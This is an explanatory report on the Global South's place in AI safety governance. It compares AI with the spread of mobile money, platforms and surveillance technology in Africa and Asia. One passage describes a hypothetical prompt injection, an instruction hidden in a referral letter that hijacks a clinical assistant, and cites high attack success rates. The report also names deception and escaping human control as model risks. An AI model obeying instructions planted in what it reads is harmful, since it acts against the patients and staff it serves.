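# The Global South in AI safety governance, and the risk of repeating the unequal distribution of digital benefits

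## What inclusion in AI safety governance means

AI safety governance is the set of laws, standards, tests, public bodies and international agreements through which governments and companies try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. A few countries do most of this work, largely those whose companies build the systems. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. People use AI systems almost everywhere, and over a billion now use conversational AI every week. Inclusion here concerns the people who live with these systems in countries that neither build them nor write the rules for them.

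### The Global South and its differences

"Global South" means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The grouping is political, so it excludes Australia and New Zealand even though they are in the Southern Hemisphere. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", including Okolo (2025) in *A new writing series*, which introduced a set of commentaries on AI safety for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

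The boundaries of the Global South are unclear. Okolo's Global Majority includes the Middle East, and with it the United Arab Emirates, which has its own family of AI models. Microsoft's statistics on AI use put the Emirates and Singapore in the North. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, an article on the Polish news site Forsal.pl, calls that choice misleading. China often sides with the South in United Nations politics, but its companies build leading AI models, and its position in AI has little in common with Malawi's.

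Even the countries that clearly belong to the Global South differ a great deal. India launched an AI safety institute (a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government on their risks) in January 2025, the first in the Global Majority according to Okolo. Brazil has drafted AI policies and has a home-grown safety research group. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) records that Kenya has joined the international network of safety institutes and set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for trying out new AI applications. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put AI use below 10 per cent of working-age people in some of the least developed countries, the United Nations category for the poorest and most economically fragile states. It also found less use in countries such as Malawi and Laos than their income and internet access would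 predict. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, dominate there. Advice that suits India, such as funding a national testing laboratory, may be of no use in Malawi.

### Models, compute and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026. The United Nations panel recounts that advanced preview models that spring found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for exceptional security. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train, run or test a model. A good laptop can run a small model, but training a frontier model takes clusters of chips that only a handful of firms own, most of them in the United States and China.

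Everyone else either uses a model through an API or downloads an open-weight one. With API access, the model runs on the provider's machines and the customer uses it over the internet. A start-up in Nairobi might send each user's question to a data centre abroad and receive an answer, but the provider can change the service or cut it off. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Sensitive data can then stay in the country and nobody can revoke the model, but nobody can stop a user from removing its safeguards either.

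An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. CyberGym, for instance, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known security flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best 2026 preview models succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent a year earlier. AI safety institutes run such tests, though Orembo points out that the institutes rely on voluntary arrangements with developers for access to the models.

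### Two meanings of AI safety

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, wrote her essay after the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. She distinguishes two kinds of risk that such tests could look for, model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model is capable of, such as deceiving people, helping with a biological or cyber attack, or acting outside human control. Deployment risk comes from how, where and by whom a system is used. Her examples are a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language it was not properly trained on.

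She complains that international safety work mostly measures model risk, though she calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate. Okolo, writing seventeen months earlier, was harsher and described the safety debate as preoccupied with speculative existential risks. "Speculative" is less accurate after the cyber results of 2026, but the complaint that everyday harms are neglected doesn't depend on it.

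Orembo thinks the neglect matters because safety instruments depend on conditions already being in place. A transparency report, for example, does some good only where a regulator, a court or a newspaper can act on it. The conditions she has in mind are close to institutional preparedness, a country's ability, through laws, staff, budgets and public bodies, to choose, check, monitor and correct the AI systems it uses.

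Suppose a developer builds an AI medical assistant to answer health workers' questions and tests it in English. It passes because it gives correct answers, hedges where it should and refuses to explain how to make a poison. A nurse in northern Nigeria then asks it in Hausa, which the developer didn't test, about a sick child, and it confidently gives a wrong dose. The model is the same one that passed, but the language, the treatment guidelines and the chance that a doctor will catch the mistake are different.

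*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested five small models that a clinic could run on its own machines, two of them tuned for medicine, and one frontier model accessed through an API. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored 128 answers in English and Hausa against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. The frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the raters judged none of its answers harmful. Because it handled the same questions in Hausa, neither the language nor the medicine can explain the deficit found in the small models. The remaining explanation is the kind of model, and small models are the kind a poorly funded clinic can realistically run. With about twenty answers per model, the study is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but it shows that a good result in English, or on a frontier model, is weak evidence of how the system in the clinic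 will perform.

Some failures of this kind are glaring. The United Nations panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that told patients they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. Safety tests can miss other failures. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of AI safety in African languages, warns that a garbled answer can look like a refusal, so a model that writes a language badly may be scored as cautious.

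Giving the nurse the frontier model would probably help, but it requires a steady connection, money for every query and a provider that keeps the service open. It also brings model risk into the clinic. If the assistant reads referral letters and updates patient records, someone could hijack it by hiding an instruction in a letter. The United Nations panel reports that such attacks have succeeded against widely used coding agents in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Testing the assistant in Hausa would not reveal that weakness. The panel also judges the South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. A hospital in Kano therefore has reason to care about both kinds of risk, even if the second receives nearly all the attention abroad.

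Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, instead divide the field into proximate and structural safety. Proximate safety concerns near-term and fairly tractable risks from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns longer-term risks that are harder to reverse: AI-enabled power concentrated in a few states or companies, weakened democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They present the division as their own heuristic and rank neither category above the other.

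Orembo sorts harms by where they come from, separating deployment risks from model risks. Iluobe and Selvan sort them into proximate and structural risks, by how soon they arrive and who could deal with them. A national regulator can do something about election deepfakes, whereas no single African government can do much about the concentration of frontier AI. The two distinctions match in easy cases. A welfare system that wrongly cuts off a family is a proximate deployment risk, and a model that slips out of human control is a structural model risk. But AI-assisted cybercrime is proximate and still comes from what the model can do. Concentrated power is structural, yet neither testing the model nor inspecting a particular deployment would detect it.

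The two essays also criticise different parties. Orembo criticises an international agenda that overlooks deployment risk, while Iluobe and Selvan criticise African governments. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements, 13 national strategies, and African Union documents, and found that safety, where it came up, almost always meant proximate safety. These sources show how governments present AI in public but give little evidence of what officials do. The two criticisms are still compatible, because a government can be right that the international agenda ignores its citizens' daily troubles and also neglect its own growing dependence on a few foreign firms.

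### Four things that inclusion can mean

A call for "inclusion" may mean that more people should use AI, or that more countries should build or adapt it, test it, or decide its rules.

Use is the easiest form of inclusion to count. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5 per cent of people in the North and 15.4 per cent in the South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 24.7 and 14.1 per cent in the second half of 2025. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release, gives 28.8 and 16.2 per cent for the second quarter.

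The gap has thus widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. Microsoft says adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North in the first quarter, which is true in percentage points. Relative to where each group started, adoption grew by about 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South, and the North's adoption rate has stayed at roughly 1.8 times the South's throughout. The gap is not closing, but whether it is getting worse depends on which measure one cares about.

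AI adoption also varies widely around the averages. South Africa reached 23.1 per cent in the first quarter, well above the world figure of 17.8 per cent, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). Thailand was at 13.4 per cent in the second quarter, according to a Thai-language article on Microsoft's figures by the news agency InfoQuest (2026).

All these figures are less precise than their decimal points suggest. Microsoft counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who visited one of 19 AI tools even once in the period, according to Forsal.pl, so daily users and one-time visitors count equally. The estimates rest mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products, according to Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report. Microsoft adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, and the estimates depend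 heavily on this adjustment in countries where most people go online by phone.

A country can benefit from using AI even if no one there owns any part of it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The screening prevented blindness because a care network was already in place to treat the patients it flagged.

Building AI doesn't follow from using it. The United States, whose companies make most of the leading models, ranked 21st in Microsoft's first-quarter table of AI use, at 31.3 per cent. China was at 16.4 per cent, below South Africa, although China's official figure is much higher. Far more countries can adapt a model than build one from scratch. Developers in the South have already tuned open-weight models for crop forecasts and medical imaging.

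A country may use AI widely and adapt it skilfully but still have to rely on a foreign developer's assurance that it is safe. Inclusion in testing would change that, but it requires two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the compute, data, funding and model access the evaluation depends on. A ministry that can propose a Hausa test but can't get access to the model has some design authority but no infrastructure authority. Kenya is the only African country in the network of safety institutes, and Orembo says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

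By inclusion, diplomats usually mean taking part in deciding the rules. In Geneva, a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the South, that take no part in the major governance discussions. But a government with no test results of its own gains less from joining those discussions. Progress in one respect also does not guarantee progress in another. If use rises quickly while testing does not increase, more people depend on systems that nobody has checked in their language.

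### The central worry as a causal claim

The fear behind most of this literature is that ownership and rule-making will stay in a few countries while the harms fall where protection is weakest. The argument is that the countries that own the models and write the rules choose tests that reflect their own languages, institutions and fears, so failures elsewhere go unrecorded. In this account, those failures do the most damage where courts, regulators and the press are too weak to stop them, and because they are unrecorded, they have no effect on the next round of rules. Costa Rica's science minister made part of this argument in Geneva, observing that when infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about risk.

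Each step could be false. If frontier models become good at Hausa without anyone in Nigeria owning or regulating them, as the clinical study gives some reason to expect, then ownership matters less than claimed. A small group of well-equipped testers might also protect everyone from a dangerous cyber capability better than a large assembly could. And if the harm from a surveillance or welfare system depends far more on the government that bought it than on where the software came from, then the cause is domestic and representation in Geneva will not remove it.

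The United Nations panel finds the Global South disproportionately exposed, and points to reliance on foreign software, limited capacity to respond and gaps in data. This is good evidence that exposure is unequal, but much weaker evidence that concentrated ownership and rule-making cause the inequality, because poverty and weak institutions alone might produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which a technology spread widely while its ownership stayed concentrated. Mobile phones, the internet and social media have been in use long enough to look for such cases there.

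## How earlier digital technologies distributed their gains

Digital technology reached poor countries far faster than earlier inventions did. Indonesia waited 160 years after the steamship's invention to benefit from it, and Kenya waited 60 years for electricity, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016: Digital Dividends*. Mobile phones and the internet took only a few years. By the mid-2010s, about eight in ten people in developing countries owned a mobile phone, and more households there had a phone than electricity.

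The companies that earned the most from earlier digital technologies remained concentrated in a few places. Judging who benefited requires separating users' gains from owners' gains. A country's people can benefit greatly as users, by sending money more cheaply, finding work and saving time with online searches, yet receive almost none of the profits and rising share prices that go to owners.

### Why the income collected in a few places

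A search engine or social network is expensive to build, but serving one more person costs almost nothing. Suppose a platform costs $100 million a year to run, plus ten cents for each user. The cost per user is $100.10 with a million users and 20 cents with a billion. A newcomer in Dakar with a million users would have to charge far more for the same service or lose money for years. The World Bank concluded that the economics of the internet favour natural monopolies, which are markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several.

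Network effects widen a leading company's advantage. A marketplace with more buyers attracts more sellers, which in turn attracts more buyers, and people join the social network their friends already use. The *Digital Economy Report 2019*, from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), describes two further causes. More users produce more data, which the company uses to improve the service and sell better-targeted advertising. Switching to another service also becomes inconvenient once people keep their contacts, photographs and payments in one place. A company with all these advantages can also buy its rivals, as Facebook did with WhatsApp.

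People everywhere produce data, but few countries have companies that can turn it into something to sell. UNCTAD warned that other countries could become "mere providers of raw data" and have to pay for the products made from it. Even the developers of a successful local app may send part of their revenue abroad to rent servers from a foreign cloud company. American and Chinese firms together had more than 75 per cent of the public cloud market in 2019. The two countries also held 75 per cent of patents related to blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, so others might need a licence to use the patented technology.

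Local firms sometimes beat foreign rivals, perhaps because they know a city's traffic or search habits better. Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, beat every foreign competitor at home. But the same economics made its Nairobi-based operator, Safaricom, a dominant company, and according to the World Bank, Safaricom then resisted the entry of competing providers.

### One advertising payment

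In a hypothetical but typical case, a carpenter in Lilongwe, Malawi, pays ten dollars to advertise his tables on a large American social network. The company's software identifies people nearby who have looked at furniture, using records those people created by browsing. The carpenter's bank sends the ten dollars abroad, typically to a sales subsidiary in a country such as Ireland. The subsidiary pays other parts of the group for software, data centres and the use of the brand. Any profit belongs to the company's shareholders.

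Malawi's tax authority gets little or none of that profit. Under the traditional rule, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, and this company has no office or staff in Malawi. UNCTAD argued that the users' governments should have the right to tax the platforms, because users create value in one place while companies pay tax in another. In 2019 negotiators hoped to settle the matter by the end of 2020. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 to move some taxing rights towards the countries where the customers are, but the treaty had not taken effect when the United States disowned the deal in January 2025. By then Kenya had introduced its own tax on foreign digital companies, at 1.5 per cent of their Kenyan revenue.

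Some of the gain stays in Malawi. The carpenter sells more tables, a buyer finds one she likes, and the phone company earns something on the data. The sum that leaves is also smaller than you would expect from the number of users. Meta, Facebook's owner, reported revenue of about 68 dollars per Facebook user in the United States and Canada for the last quarter of 2023, and less than 6 dollars in Asia and the Pacific. American advertising pays for much of a service that people in poorer countries use free. But because a poor country brings in so little revenue, it has little commercial influence over the company, however many of its citizens sign up.

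### Measuring the concentration

According to UNCTAD, American and Chinese firms accounted for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms in 2019. Europe had 4 per cent, and Africa and Latin America together had 1 per cent. These figures are based on what investors think the companies are worth, including expected future profits, so they are not shares of income. They also don't fit well with the idea of a divide between North and South, as UNCTAD pointed out. Europe owns almost as little of the platform economy as the South does, yet it is rich and has regulators able to constrain the platforms. Low platform ownership therefore can't be the only reason Malawi is more vulnerable than Belgium.

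Later figures show sales and assets becoming more concentrated in the largest firms. According to UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk*, the top five digital multinationals' share of sales rose from 21 per cent in 2017 to 48 per cent in 2025, and their share of assets from 17 to 35 per cent. The paper does not state which companies make up the total, so the trend is more informative than the levels. Governments took 153 actions to restore competition in digital markets in 2024, up from 14 in 2020. Most of the activity was in Europe and Asia. Africa and Latin America lagged because their authorities had less capacity and less access to data.

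Research spending, which shapes the next generation of products, is just as unequal. According to UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, 100 companies account for about 40 per cent of it, though it is unclear from the wording whether this means 40 per cent of all business research or only of research by the 2,500 biggest spenders. About half of the 100 companies have their headquarters in the United States. China's share of the 100 grew from 2 to 13 per cent in ten years, and no other developing country has any. China's rise shows that a latecomer can join this group, but China had a protected home market of a billion people, which few other latecomers have.

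Trade figures suggest a milder inequality. Developing economies exported an estimated $1.3 trillion of digitally deliverable services in 2025, compared with almost $4.2 trillion from developed economies. These are services that a firm can supply online, such as software or consulting. According to UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology* (2026), developing economies' exports grew slightly faster, by 10 per cent compared with 9 per cent, but a small number of successful exporters is leaving the others behind. In the least developed countries, the share of such services in all service exports fell from 16 per cent in 2018 to 15 per cent, while the world share rose from 50 to 56 per cent over the same period.

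### Free Basics and the terms of access

In 2015 Facebook and the mobile operator Reliance Communications began offering Indians access to a small set of websites, including Facebook, without data charges. The rest of the internet cost the usual price. Facebook first called the service Internet.org and later Free Basics.

The case for Free Basics, Facebook's free but limited internet service, was strong in India. According to the World Bank, more than a billion Indians were offline. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, compared the service to a public library, which does not hold every book but still does a lot of good. Any developer who met the technical rules could join without a fee, and Facebook maintained that many users soon moved on to paying for the full internet.

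Indian campaigners answered that Facebook wrote the technical rules and that the traffic passed through its servers. An Indian start-up outside the bundle would have to compete against free services, and new users might think the bundle was the whole internet. A company that decides which sites are free for the poorest users has considerable influence over which businesses and newspapers reach them, even if a limited connection might be better than none for the person who has it. Facebook hurt its own case by prompting users to send the regulator ready-made messages of support that did not answer the questions the regulator had asked the public.

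In February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India barred operators from charging different prices for data depending on the content. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days. People with no other internet access were worse off, at least for a while. In September 2016 a new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market with months of free data for the whole internet, and data prices fell sharply. Competition among carriers expanded access more than Free Basics had promised to, though the regulator could hardly have counted on that when it ruled.

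India came to have more Facebook and WhatsApp users than any other country, and in 2020 Facebook bought nearly 10 per cent of Jio's parent company. India had shown that a capable regulator in the South can refuse a global company's terms of access, but Facebook still owned both platforms.

### What users gained in Kenya and along the cables

The best-known evidence that poor people gain from digital technology concerns M-Pesa, which Safaricom launched in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and sends the value by text message to a recipient, who collects cash from another agent. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016) followed Kenyan households in repeated surveys from 2008 to 2014. They compared households by how much the number of agents within a kilometre had grown between 2008 and 2010, because comparing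 M-Pesa users with non-users would have been misleading when people who sign up early tend to be better off anyway.

Kenyan households that gained more M-Pesa agents nearby consumed more per person in 2014. Suri and Jack estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. The effects were larger in households headed by women, and an estimated 185,000 women moved from farming into business or retail. The likely mechanism is that M-Pesa let relatives further away send money cheaply. In an earlier study, Suri and Jack found that these transfers let users keep their consumption almost unchanged after a bad harvest or an illness, while non-users cut theirs by about 7 per cent.

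Safaricom didn't place its agents at random. If it favoured places that were about to prosper anyway, Suri and Jack's estimate of M-Pesa's effect on poverty is too high. They checked for this, but no check can rule it out entirely. Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere (2019) objected that the study neglected debt and the many small businesses that fail, and that M-Pesa's profits flowed to shareholders, many of them foreign. The objection about debt bears on the poverty estimate, but the one about shareholders doesn't, since a family can escape poverty through a service whose profits go elsewhere. In those years Britain's Vodafone held 40 per cent of Safaricom and the Kenyan government 35 per cent, so the owners' gains went partly to Kenya and partly abroad.

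*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, 2019) examines how faster internet affected employment. Undersea cables reached different African coasts at different times around 2010 and sped up the internet mainly in places near the existing land network. Hjort and Poulsen used three sets of survey data from 12 countries to compare people within about 500 metres of that network with people further away, before and after a cable landed. The probability of having a job rose by 6.9 per cent in one group of countries, 13.2 per cent in another and 3.1 per cent in South Africa, relative to the less connected areas. Skilled occupations grew most, but people with less schooling gained too, and Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere.

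This result now looks less reliable than the Kenyan one. David Roodman (2024) reanalysed the data and attributed much of the effect to errors in mapping locations. He also objected that most of the surveys record where people live too coarsely to tell who is within 500 metres of a cable. Faster internet may well create jobs in Africa, but it is hard to tell from this study how large the effect is.

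Evidence that doesn't depend on either M-Pesa study also suggests that mobile phones made people better off. In rural Peru, access to mobile phones raised household consumption by 11 per cent between 2004 and 2009 and cut poverty by 8 percentage points, according to research cited by the World Bank. In a survey of 12 African countries, 65 per cent of people thought their family was better off because of mobile phones. The Bank nonetheless judged that better-educated and better-connected people had received most of the benefits. The median phone owner in Africa spent over 13 per cent of monthly income on calls and texts.

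How the gains were distributed depended heavily on competition rules, skills and accountable institutions, which the World Bank calls "analog complements". In Kenya, for example, the central bank let a phone company transfer money without a banking licence, and tens of thousands of agents were available to pay out cash for transfers sent by text message.

### How far the precedent fits AI

Some writers think AI is repeating the pattern in a harsher form. Imran Khalid, a columnist in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, describes an economy in which companies take raw data from poor countries, refine it in technology centres and sell it back as software. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, speak of technological colonialism. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental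 research body, Danish (2026) also says that AI companies capture value from the South's data.

Data is only partly comparable to raw materials because copying it, unlike mining copper, does not reduce the supply. Nigeria still has all its Hausa text after a developer copies it, but it may lose payment or the chance to bargain. Nobody seems to know how much that loss is worth, and Danish asked the United Nations panel on AI to work it out. Counting the data would not be enough, because any one country's text may add very little value to a model trained on most of the internet.

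Capital cost is a stronger barrier in AI than it was for platforms. Facebook began in a student dormitory, and Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook paid a billion dollars for it. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a single leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. UNCTAD adds that the existing technology giants control most of the chips, cloud services, talent and data. In its latest flagship study, the World Bank accepts that the AI frontier is out of reach for most developing countries in the near term, according to Polity's summary, *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

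Patents also remain concentrated, though their geography has changed. Okolo and Raji put China's share of AI patents at 69.7 per cent and the United States' share at 14.2 per cent. American companies make most of the leading models, so patents are evidently a poor guide to who will earn the money.

Network effects look weaker for AI chatbots than for earlier digital platforms. A chatbot isn't much more useful to a student in Accra because her friends use it too, and she can easily try a competing one. Switching could become harder as assistants store years of a person's history or take over her email and payments.

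Every AI answer takes processor time, so serving a billion users is far more expensive for an AI company than it was for a search engine. This makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it also makes free service harder to sustain for people whose attention is worth little to advertisers. For now, investors often cover the cost. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans. The offer resembles Free Basics without the restricted list of websites, and OpenAI can likewise end it when it chooses.

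Falling prices weaken the analogy between AI and earlier digital technologies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments companies bill by) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Those prices are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models remain much more expensive. Downloadable models are a larger break with the past. A firm in Nairobi can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, whereas it could never copy Facebook's user base or Google's index of the web. The firm still needs hardware, though, and the developer may keep its next model private.

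The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. It could make 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 per cent expected in rich ones. These are estimates of which jobs AI could affect, and the gains depend on electricity, internet connections and skills that many countries lack. The averages may also hide greater harm in particular places. UNCTAD fears that labour-saving technologies will erode the advantage of low wages, which would do the most damage where exports depend on cheap labour.

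The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that developing countries need not build the largest models but must adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions. It also warns against deeper dependence on any single supplier. The history of M-Pesa fits this advice fairly well, since Kenyans gained a good deal from the service while Vodafone was its operator's largest shareholder. The digital record supports the Bank's position better than it supports Khalid's claim that a country without its own hardware faces permanent subordination.

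Suri and Jack measured consumption, and Hjort and Poulsen measured employment, but neither study was designed to detect whether a technology also exposed people to surveillance or incitement. Cheap access does not by itself give anyone a reason to prevent such harm. A company that earns a few dollars a year from each user in Malawi has little commercial reason to test its model in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, even if the model is useful and free.

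## Who bore the costs of digital surveillance

The profits from surveillance technology go to the supplier, as they do with phones and social networks, but the people who use the technology are different from the people who live with its effects. A family in Kenya pays for M-Pesa because the service is worth the fee, and can stop using it when it isn't. In Kampala, the police are the customer for facial recognition cameras, and the people who walk past them have made no such choice. Their taxes help pay for the system whether it protects them from thieves or records them on the way to a protest.

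### How a camera system reaches a city

Vendors sell governments "safe city" or "smart city" packages of street cameras, software that recognises faces and number plates, and a command centre where officers watch the results. Governments often borrow to buy them. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, might lend $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. State support also lets Chinese firms bid 30 to 40 per cent below American or European ones, according to *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The manufacturer gets a sale that the government might not otherwise have been able to finance, and the bank earns interest. The government gets its command centre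 now, but taxpayers repay the loan for years, often under leaders who didn't sign it.

In 2012 Ghana's government agreed to pay $176 million for a first phase of 800 surveillance cameras, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. In 2018 it ordered 8,400 more, with $200 million from China Eximbank and $35.5 million from Barclays Bank of Ghana. That comes to about $220,000 per camera in the first phase and $28,000 in the second. The first contract presumably paid for networks and control rooms as well, but without an itemised contract, Ghanaian taxpayers can't tell whether that explains the eightfold difference.

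Contracts of this kind are rarely open to inspection. Wairagala Wakabi, head of the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA, says in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* that parliaments and the public seldom learn how the systems work, how the operators store the data or who can see it. Secrecy benefits both the vendor and the officials, because rivals cannot challenge the price and the officials do not have to justify the purchase. Wakabi adds that buyers come to depend on the vendor for maintenance and upgrades, so the country keeps paying after the loan has run out.

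Police and intelligence services decide whom to watch. Uganda bought a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million, and police there claimed that the cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) traces this figure to the aftermath of anti-government protests in November 2020. The figure doesn't separate people who had committed crimes from those who had only marched. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had personally helped officials in Uganda and Zambia intercept opponents' messages and track their phones. Huawei denied this.

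People need a court or regulator that can intervene when a surveillance system misidentifies them or identifies them at a lawful protest. Wakabi says none of the 11 African countries he and his colleagues studied has a legal framework able to balance security against fundamental rights. The person arrested therefore bears the consequences of a mistake.

It is often hard to connect a particular arrest to a particular surveillance product. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) describes Solomon Akuma, a Nigerian pharmacist whom the authorities held for three months without trial over an alleged post criticising the president. It also describes Gregory Gondwe, a Malawian journalist who said that the police had tracked his calls and knew his exact location. These are serious harms, but neither account identifies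 the technology, and police can find a critic's post without buying surveillance tools.

### What the spending and export studies measured

The political scientist Steven Feldstein made the first broad count in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). He searched news reports, company documents and other public material on 176 countries and found AI surveillance in at least 75. Technology linked to Chinese companies was in 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32, with IBM in 11, Palantir in nine and Cisco in six, while Japan's NEC supplied 14. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had such systems, but Feldstein expected that to change.

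Feldstein compiled his index with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. It records only whether a country has the technology, so it counts a pilot project the same as a nationwide network and lawful uses the same as abuses. He warned that Huawei had reason to exaggerate its reach and that other suppliers kept quiet. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, objects that the index greatly understates how widely AI cameras, particularly Hikvision's, were on sale.

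*Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the governments of Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia together spend at least $1 billion a year on surveillance technology, broadly defined to include street cameras, biometric identification and the interception of phone and internet traffic. The estimate is based on procurement notices, export licences, press releases and similar records. Chinese firms dominate the supply of cameras in public places, American and British firms dominate social media monitoring, and Germany, Italy and Israel are the main exporters of software for hacking phones.

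This total probably includes some projects that are not surveillance in the ordinary sense. Biometric Update's *Surveillance report opts for vague biometrics fear over specificity* points to a $50 million contract under which the German company Dermalog verifies the fingerprints of Nigerian bank customers to prevent fraud. A bank that checks a customer's identity is not tracking them, although a fingerprint database could help a government track people.

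*Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, the newest study from the same institute (IPS, March 2026), covers only AI-enabled monitoring of public spaces. It found at least $2 billion of spending to date in 11 countries. Nigeria had spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The study had no figures for two of the countries and incomplete figures for the other nine, so the real total must be higher. The earlier study recorded $2.7 billion of known Nigerian contracts between 2013 and 2022, but that sum covered many more kinds of technology, so Nigeria's lower figure in the new study does not mean that its spending collapsed.

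Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $350 per person on surveillance technology, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. It has long been one of Africa's most stable democracies, which does not fit the idea that this technology goes mainly to dictators.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tested that idea worldwide in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They collected company announcements and news reports, used software to pick out possible deals, and had people check them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with China as the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Strong democracies were the importers in an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. That gap reflects wealth as well as politics, so they compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies and adjusted for national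 income and distance.

After these adjustments, China's tendency to sell to autocracies and weak democracies rather than strong democracies was about 22 percentage points greater for surveillance AI than for its other advanced exports. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such bias. Beraja and colleagues worried that American firms might hide sales to unpopular governments, but their comparisons of China with the rest of the world barely changed when they excluded the United States.

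They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Imports did not rise before the unrest, and the same governments did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Strong democracies showed no such pattern. This is good evidence about why governments buy surveillance AI, but weaker evidence about its effects. Elections became less fair around the time of these purchases, but a government tightening control will also do many other things that make elections less fair.

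### Spyware and the people it targets

Spyware targets fewer people than a camera network does, but it reveals much more about each of them. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to an infected phone's messages, photographs, location and microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments, for use against serious crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry must approve its exports.

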